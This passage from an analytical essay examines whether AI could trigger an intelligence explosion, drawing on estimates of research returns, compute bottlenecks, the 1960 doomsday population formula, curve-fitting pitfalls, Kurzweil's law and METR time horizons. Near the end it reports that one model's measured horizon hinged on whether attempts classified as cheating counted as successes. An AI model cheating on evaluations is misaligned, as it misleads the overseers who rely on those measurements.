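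More careful estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several, including work on computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and on two fields by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Tadepalli's own estimate uses the computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score, mainly when it runs rather than during training.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
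|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Forethought first put its best guess at about 1 to 4, partly because AI models also gain new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. It then lowered the guess to about 0.5 to 2 because past software progress happened while computing power was growing. Growth is linear at 0.5, while at 2 the formula goes to infinity less than four months after a first doubling of one month.

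Chan and colleagues explain why existing estimates of r could be too high or too low. Most measure how efficiently people can train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a computer can run depends on how efficiently the finished model operates. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published authors, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Many estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and including these would raise r. Historical values of r also reflect how often human researchers duplicate one another's work. The teams of 100 agents that converged on the same ideas suggest that copies of a single model may do so more often.

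Using averages from Ho and Whitfill, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the last. But they assume that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers duplicate work. If doubling the researchers only doubles the speed and r stays the same, the tenfold increase takes nearly two years.

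### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines may reach human intelligence, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. Advocates of a singularity usually have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person, so growth would have to keep accelerating over a very wide range. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Ordinary exponential growth may also be too slow to count as an explosion, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow about a thousandfold.

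He also objects that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research on them about 18-fold.

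The same history of chips can support the opposite conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* compares a similar 18-fold increase in investment from 1971 to 2011 with a millionfold increase in the computing power of a chip. That is about 4.2 doublings of investment and about 20 of computing power, so each doubling of investment brought almost five doublings of computing power. Forethought reports an r of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for recent AI chips, though it thinks both may be too high. Research can therefore become much harder while r stays far above 1. People, not chips, did the research, and their number did not double whenever chips improved, so the improvements did not set off an explosion.

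So diminishing returns alone do not rule out an intelligence explosion. r already includes them, and the dispute is about whether they are steep enough to bring r below 1. Thorstad's examples are still a good reason not to assume a high r for AI, because fields differ so much. Drug research became far less productive over the same decades in which chips improved a millionfold.

Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. His opponents agree that such limits exist, and Forethought expects r to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed stock of computers can run. But it sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability, since humans are probably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Training an AI that can replace researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that AI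 could learn much more efficiently.

This is a reasonable argument that better software is possible, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could find it. Genewein and colleagues expect various kinds of friction to eventually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve, and say that nobody knows at what point. It is also unclear how much a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would increase intelligence. If performance rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, as it did in chess and weather forecasting, a thousandfold gain would raise it by three times that amount.

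### Tasks that still need people

Thorstad's remaining objection is about bottlenecks. If AI speeds up most of a research project but people have to do the rest, their part soon takes up most of the time. Forethought sets this problem aside by assuming full automation. Tadepalli instead models a period in which AI's share of the tasks keeps rising but never reaches 100%.

The model separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency, that a single number such as r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. In simpler models, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to copies of a mediocre AI.

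Suppose L people do all the tasks that AI cannot. Even if AI were infinitely fast at the rest, total research output could not exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

α is AI's share of the tasks, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ = 0, every task is indispensable, and the formula gives the limit from Amdahl's law. AI that does half of the tasks can then at most double output, and AI that does 90% can raise it at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's preferred value, σ = 0.61, these limits rise to about sixfold and 370-fold.

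Acceleration can continue only if both kinds of progress are fast enough, which means that each kind's version of r must be above 1. If efficiency improves but AI takes over new tasks too slowly, people become the bottleneck. If efficiency improves too slowly as AI takes over new tasks, the fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both numbers were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust finding.

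The capability estimate relies on METR's measurements of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow a Pareto distribution and estimates its shape from 96 of METR's test tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. This infers a lot from test tasks, most of which are probably tidier than real research. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that took OpenAI's experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

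### Whether fixed computing power stops the loop

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. If ten times as many researchers share the same computers, each can run only a tenth as many experiments of a given size. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite results. In one, researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, so the loop could continue. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and extra researchers are of little use without more computing power.

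More efficient software does not solve the problem in the second case. Suppose a new method makes all training ten times as efficient. Each old experiment then takes a tenth of the computing power it did, but the company can also train a model that would previously have taken ten times as much computing power. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

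Forethought doubts that experiments have to be so large. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools. But a small experiment is useful only if its result also holds for a large model, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the available data are not enough to determine how often that happens.

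The strongest evidence for a bottleneck comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli includes among the estimates of efficiency. They trained older kinds of AI model with and without later innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 comes from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and a factor of 2.6 from all other changes. If the 2.6-fold gain were all the progress possible on a fixed stock of computers, r would be about 0.1. Estimating r from the cost of running open AI models at a fixed level of performance gives about 1.4. The lower estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a company with a fixed but very large stock could still discover methods that work well at that scale. The gap shows how much the estimate of r depends on what one counts as software progress.

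Choosing experiments better could relieve the bottleneck even if experiments have to be large. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

This ability weakens the argument that efficiency gains cancel out. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach a conclusion saves half the computing power, however large each experiment is. But a model that judges well in some situations may not judge well in the experiments that precede a new frontier model. Even a perfect researcher also has to run some experiments.

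Training takes time as well as computing power. The largest training runs can last three months or more, which would delay each generation of AI however quickly the research went. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They can also improve a finished model without training a new one. These are plausible ways to keep AI improving quickly, but any efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model better.

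### Automation in 2026

AI companies are already automating much of their own work. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from the low single digits in January 2025.

Code is only part of AI research. Favaro and Wright (2026), in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, give Anthropic's estimate for the rest. The company divided its research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted each by staff time, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The estimate depends on the models' judgement, and Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Even so, the method alone is unlikely to have produced a rise this large in five months.

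Neither percentage measures how much faster research has become. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a research project and AI does 80% of it instantly. The project then takes 76% as long as before, so research is 1.32 times as fast. AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, so ten times as much code per engineer would not necessarily mean research was ten times as fast.

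Tadepalli's formula gives a rough upper limit for the other figure. If AI does 26% of the tasks infinitely fast, people do the rest, and every task is indispensable, research can be at most 1.35 times as fast. With the preferred value of σ, the limit is about 2.2 times, and with the highest value in the range, it is almost 6 times. The actual gain must be smaller, because AI takes time, makes mistakes and needs supervision.

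Automation also seems to have been slower than Tadepalli's estimate implies. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days, the human share of the work should have fallen by about 65% in five months. At Anthropic it fell by about a quarter, from 99% to 74%. The comparison is inexact because a company may take months to hand over tasks its models can already do, and because the estimate applies only to fairly long tasks.

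Research that becomes 1.35 times as fast and then stays at that speed has had a one-time speedup. For the loop to accelerate, each improvement in AI has to make the next one arrive sooner. The share of work that AI does not directly measure this, because it only describes how people and machines divide the work. That share also cannot exceed 100%, while the speed of research has no such limit.

A better measurement is how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls over several years. If the power needed halved in eight months, then in six, then in four and a half, while the number of researchers and computers stayed the same, progress would be accelerating because of AI. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the current rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs combined.

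In practice, the numbers of researchers and computers both grow. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and more efficient software 3. Fast progress alone is therefore not a sign of recursive self-improvement, because most of this growth comes from buying more and better computers. To isolate the feedback, one would need to know how much faster software improves when AI does more of the research and everything else stays equal.

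METR regards that relationship as the most uncertain part of the problem and thinks AI companies could release much more relevant data. Chan and colleagues would like to know how the companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They conclude that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer models are probably approaching the level needed.

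### From AI research to the whole economy

Even if AI research accelerates, the rest of the economy may not. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more computation people buy when it gets cheaper. If a 1% fall in price leads people to buy 1% more, the elasticity is 1 and total spending stays about the same.

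If the price of computation falls to a hundredth of its current level and the elasticity, e, is constant, the quantity people buy grows by a factor of 100^e and total spending changes by a factor of 100^(e − 1).

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | one tenth |
| 1 | 100 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10 times as much |

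With an elasticity above 1, computation takes up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper. Below 1, it becomes abundant but economically less important, much as people with electric light do not keep buying more lamps. Quiggin says that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. He expects AI to take over the economy if AI agents become superintelligent. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unchanged, in which case most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He currently considers the second outcome a little more plausible, and cites signs that spending on tokens has levelled off.

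The evidence on demand is mixed. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, which suggests demand has kept up so far. But sales of a new product often grow fast while people are still discovering its uses. Demand also matters for the research loop, because revenue pays for new computers. If spending on computation falls as it gets cheaper, AI companies may have to rely on better software alone, which would make the value of r with fixed computing power crucial.

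Much of the economy is also physical work. When Quiggin first discussed Kurzweil's book in 2005, he could download shelves of books in minutes. But the printed copy took six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day.

Robots could change that. 80,000 Hours cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30% a year, because robots can build more robots and factories, so the workforce grows along with output. This growth is much faster than today's but still exponential. It becomes faster than exponential only if the robots and AI workers also speed up invention, so that each of them produces more as their number grows.

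## Why fitted growth curves give unreliable dates

If robots and AI workers do speed up invention, people will want to know when growth will become explosive. The last step of the argument about interacting tools is to estimate that date by fitting a curve to past growth and extending it. A famous forecast of this kind, for world population, gave the date 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### The doomsday formula

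The forecast comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Biologists often describe population growth with a logistic curve, which levels off because animals compete harder for food as their numbers grow. The curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people were different because they communicate. People can cooperate until humanity acts almost as a single player against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. This argument about people resembles the claim about connected tools.

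They expressed the idea as an equation in which growth per person rises with the population N:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

where a and k are constants. They then looked for the curve of this type that best fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The result was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. With k = 0.99, the exponent in the growth equation is 2.01, almost exactly the hyperbolic case p = 2. The typical error was about 7%. On this curve, the population always doubles in about half the time that remains before the singularity. The doubling time is therefore 34 years in 1960 but only five by late 2016.

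The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The paper's subtitle also makes the date conditional on the population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. The paper argues that people should prevent that growth by having just over two children per family, which meant roughly halving the birth rate.

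Von Foerster and colleagues were more serious about how well the formula predicts. They wrote that Charlemagne could have forecast the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960, the forecast had to go only 4% beyond the last observation. But on the curve, the population doubled just under five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years. They also calculated, for fun, that the curve extended backwards puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

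### How the forecast held up

The year 2000 is 26.87 years before 2026.87. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.99 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives 6.9 billion as the formula's value for 2000. The table compares the formula with the figures in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*, which credits the United Nations (UN). The last figure is the UN projection for 1 July 2026 in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

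| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual or projected (billions) | Formula compared with population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.04 | 8% too low |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.71 | 12% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.45 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.28 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.08 | 13% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.96 | 57% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 | 3.4 times too high |
| July 2026 | about 480 | 8.30 | 58 times too high |

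For more than thirty years the forecast looked accurate or, if anything, too low. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists James Serrin's 1975 note "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own 1987 note "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. The lecture slides *Human Population* (2018) put the break at about 1999.

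The problem is visible much earlier in the growth rates. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the formula's growth per decade rose from 17% to 21%, 27% and then 37%, while the population's actual growth fell from 22% to 20%, 19% and then 15%. The formula gave almost the right population in the mid-1990s because its curve was crossing the real one, but its growth rate then was 3% a year, about twice the true rate.

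According to Worldometer's *World Population*, annual growth peaked at 2.09% in the late 1960s. The formula passes that rate around 1980, and from then on it requires faster growth than had ever occurred. Anyone who watched only the total could have missed this for another fifteen years, because a total includes all past growth and so changes direction slowly. The same could happen with any cumulative measure, such as a count of patents or of published software tools.

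### Why the population curve broke

The simple explanation is that people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is roughly half what it was in 1960. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the average number of births per woman at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. Cohen's criticism that von Foerster did not allow for this choice applies to the formula but not to the rest of the paper, which recommended having fewer children.

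The change mattered so much because it broke the feedback loop in Korotayev's model, in which more people produced more inventions and more inventions fed more people. For most of history, living standards barely rose because population growth absorbed most of the gains. When richer families began to have fewer children, extra output made each person better off instead of adding more people.

The world economy seems to have followed a similar course. According to estimates of its size over thousands of years, its doubling time shrank until about 1960, as it would in hyperbolic growth, and then stopped shrinking. If the acceleration came from a growing number of inventors, it should have ended soon after population growth began to slow. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but they could not invent better machines.

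This account fits the timing, but the history of output is not entirely independent evidence. Few records of production exist for the distant past, so economic historians estimate past output partly from population. The number of researchers also kept growing after 1960, because more people went to university. The broken link may also be restored. If AI can do research, money will again buy more inventors, as in the loop from AI research to better AI. We could not tell from the population figures for 1960 or 2000 whether or when that will happen.

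### A date in every hyperbola

A hyperbolic formula with a positive growth rate always has a date at which it becomes infinite. Take the simplest hyperbola, C/(T − t), and draw it through two measurements, N₁ and N₂, made Δ years apart. The curve becomes infinite

Δ × N₁/(N₂ − N₁)

years after the second measurement. Whenever N₂ is larger than N₁, this is a definite number. If a tank holds 100 litres of water and an hour later holds 110, the fitted hyperbola predicts infinite water in ten hours, even if the tap has been running at a constant rate.

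Seeing how the date changes with new data is therefore more informative. The next table uses hyperbolas drawn through pairs of population figures forty years apart, all from Infoplease.

| Years used | Date at which the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1950 and 1990 | 2028 |
| 1960 and 2000 | 2040 |
| 1970 and 2010 | 2056 |
| 1980 and 2020 | 2073 |

The fitted date would stay the same if growth were hyperbolic, and would move ten years later every decade if growth were exponential. Here it moves 12, 16 and 17 years later, so growth was slower than exponential throughout. A forecaster in 1990 who had only the first row would have found impressive agreement with the 1960 paper.

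The date is also uncertain because adjusting other constants in the formula can compensate for a change in the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tested three singularity dates on population data up to 2000. All three gave decent fits, with exponents of 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, even a date around 2100 fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17. The lecture slides *Human Population* fit population figures since 1700 with both a hyperbola and a double exponential, which never becomes infinite.

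The margin of five and a half years in the 1960 paper measures how precisely the data determine the date if the formula is correct. It doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. The fit to US patents that pointed to 2027 has the same weakness.

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the formula to population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that different periods followed different curves. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BC, then somewhat faster. A curve fitted to the data before 1700 becomes infinite in 3130, which casts doubt on how well anyone at that time could have forecast the date. After 1700, growth became much faster, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From then until 2000, the population followed a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030, only a few years later than the original date.

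He does not expect an infinite population, of course. Since 2000, growth has fallen below the hyperbola, so he replaces the time remaining, T − t, with a quantity that never reaches zero:

N = 263 billion/√((T − t)² + 32²)

With T = 2030, this curve rises to a peak of 8.23 billion in that year and then falls as steeply as it rose. By 2062 the population would be back to 5.8 billion, the figure the curve gives for 1998.

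The formula still determines the date, but T, which used to mark the singularity, where the population became infinite, now marks its peak. The decline after the peak mirrors the rise because the formula squares T − t, not because of any data about births or deaths after 2030. The forecast already looks doubtful. By the UN figures in StatisticsTimes, the population reached 8.23 billion in 2025 and is growing by 0.83% in 2026, while Yakovenko's curve implies growth of about 0.4%. The comparison is not exact, because he fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. Yakovenko also allows that the peak may come ten or twenty years later, a delay that is tiny on the scale of human history, as he says, but matters a great deal to anyone who wants a date.

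### Telling a logistic curve from an exponential

Forecasts based on exponential growth avoid the built-in date, but exponential growth can be hard to tell from the early part of a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, logistic growth is only 10% slower than exponential growth, so a quantity that would otherwise grow by 2% a year grows by 1.8%. Its total is also only 10% below the exponential it started on.

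A forecaster may not notice a gap of 10%, because they do not know the original exponential and have to fit one to the data. Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve exactly and rises from 1% of its ceiling to 10%. An exponential that passes through both ends of this stretch, with a growth rate about 4% lower than k, stays within 3% of the logistic curve in between. The population estimates that von Foerster and his colleagues used differed from their formula by 7%. With data that noisy, a forecaster could not tell from a tenfold increase which curve was correct.

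The difference becomes obvious later, once the technology reaches half its ceiling and can at most double. By then, a forecast made at 10% of the ceiling may already be badly wrong. An exponential fitted between 1% and 10% would predict another tenfold increase in the same amount of time, which would take the technology to its ceiling when the true curve had reached only about 55% of it.

Theory can sometimes reveal a limit to growth when the data can't. A solar cell can't turn more than 100% of sunlight into electricity, so a forecaster knows that its efficiency has a ceiling and roughly where it is. For a broad quantity such as "technological capability", nobody knows the ceiling or even what units to state it in.

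### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is an attempt to find a single trend behind the whole history of technology. He introduced it in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and developed it in a 2001 essay. According to the law, the rate of change in evolutionary systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially. He predicted that the 21st century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubles every ten years, a century produces roughly 15,000 years of progress, so exponential growth is enough to reach a figure of this size.

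His mathematical model has two main quantities. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a given cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. More knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster. Together these assumptions give

dW/dt = cW

which is exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate g, and multiplies the effect:

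dW/dt = ce^(gt)W

The solution is a double exponential. Neither version becomes infinite at any date, which agrees with Kurzweil's statement that growth rates remain finite. His date for the singularity, 2045, is instead the year in which he expects machine intelligence to pass a billion times the power of all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He chose that threshold, and a different one would have given a different year.

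To show that the law applies to more than computers, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between the milestones shrink toward the present, and the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

But the choice of milestones can produce such a line by itself. Suppose someone lists one major event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, so the events appear to converge on the present. A list made the same way in 1026 would have appeared to converge on 1026. People also know more about recent events and divide them more finely. For example, a list may treat the whole spread of stone tools as one milestone but count the telephone, the radio and the computer separately.

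Kurzweil answered this objection by combining lists from many sources, including encyclopedias and museums. The lists all showed a similar pattern, so he probably did not pick events to suit the law. But combining them does not remove a bias that they all share, and they were all compiled at roughly the same date.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled many of these lists, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he used the gaps between milestones in thirteen data sets to estimate how fast complexity was growing, and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change had already reached its maximum and would decline. He accuses Kurzweil of lacking scientific rigour and of mistaking the early part of an S-curve for an exponential.

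In 2021, Modis checked the exponential trend against recent events. If the trend had held, the previous twenty years would have produced about five new milestones, each as important as nuclear energy, the transistor or the Internet. He found none. The test is fair in principle because it uses years that were not in the original lists, but it depends on one person's judgement of what counts as a milestone, and recent events are the hardest to judge. Someone who counts the deep learning methods behind today's AI models would find at least one. The gaps between milestones are also meaningful only if the milestones are equally important, and there is no agreed way to measure importance.

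Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that overall growth does not level off because inventors develop a replacement when a technology approaches its limits. Computing moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the cost of a calculation kept falling. In an updated version of his chart, which covers about 120 years, the seven latest machines all use Nvidia graphics processors, which took over as ordinary processors improved more slowly.

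This is a good reply to the claim that an exponential trend must end when a particular technology does. But a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each multiplies performance by the same factor. Suppose each technology improves performance tenfold and the first takes ten years. If every successor also takes ten years, the first five technologies bring a 100,000-fold improvement in 50 years. If each takes 20% longer than the last, the same improvement takes 74 years, and the growth rate keeps falling.

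A technology is not always succeeded by a better one. Jets replaced propellers on long flights and almost doubled their speed, and Concorde then doubled it again. But Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and today's airliners are about as fast as those of the 1960s. Defending the law requires a reason to expect computing to behave more like its own past than like air travel, and a long record of successful replacements is only part of such a reason.

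The updated chart also depends on how one measures progress. Graphics processors perform a huge number of calculations at once, which suits AI models well. They help much less with programs in which each step needs the result of the one before. Progress since the early 2000s would look far less regular if it were measured by the speed of such programs.

### Forecasts of a plateau

None of this makes it safe to predict that growth will soon stop. Suppose two technologies follow logistic curves that start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 10.9, and a pure exponential with the same start would be at 11. A measurement error of 10% would hide the difference between the two technologies, although the first will improve tenfold from there and the second almost a hundredfold.

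World population is again an example. In 1960, other forecasters expected it to start levelling off around 1980, according to *Human Population*. It was 4.45 billion in 1980 and has since grown by almost four billion. For the rest of the century, the formula with an absurd ending gave better forecasts than the sensible-looking curves that flattened out.

Forecasts of the coming peak also differ widely:

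| Forecast | Year of peak | Population at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 2030 | 8.23 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 2056 | 9.0 billion |
| United Nations | mid-2080s | 10.3 billion |

*新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, reports an August 2026 forecast by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They think 2026, the year of the supposed doomsday, may be the first in which women worldwide have too few children to replace their generation. The United Nations now gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

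Demographers have better evidence than the shape of a curve, because they can count women of childbearing age and ask how many children they have. The United Nations attributes 79% of the population growth it expects up to 2054 to the current age structure, since the young people who will become parents are already alive. Forecasts diverge later, when population size depends mainly on how many children will be born to people who are now very young or not yet born themselves.

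## How trend extrapolation has performed for AI

AI forecasters have no data comparable to a count of future parents. They mostly extend past trends, as von Foerster did, and enough of their forecasts have now come due to compare with what happened.

### The time horizon

Most of these forecasts extend METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Ordinary benchmarks give a percentage, which cannot exceed 100 and means little outside the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

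1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures.

The curve has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ t = α/β.

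A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals start without knowing the project, as a new freelancer would, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

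| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | measured by November 2026 | about a work week |

The GPT-4 value is from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), and the Opus 4.5 value is from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors. The last row is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the figure from a report in The Information.

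Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* lowered METR's estimate for the years since 2023 from 165 days to 131. According to Faisal, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months (110 days), which means tenfold growth in a year.

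Faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, would look much the same over so few years as a single change from slow exponential growth to fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding correct results. If the companies' heavy investment in this method caused the acceleration, the acceleration may not continue once they have less room to expand this training.

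### How well the horizon measures ability

The doubling time of METR's time horizon is better established than any single horizon measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but this remains untested.

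The older suite has few long tasks, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours with that suite unreliable. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Scoring rules can matter even more. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts it classified as cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

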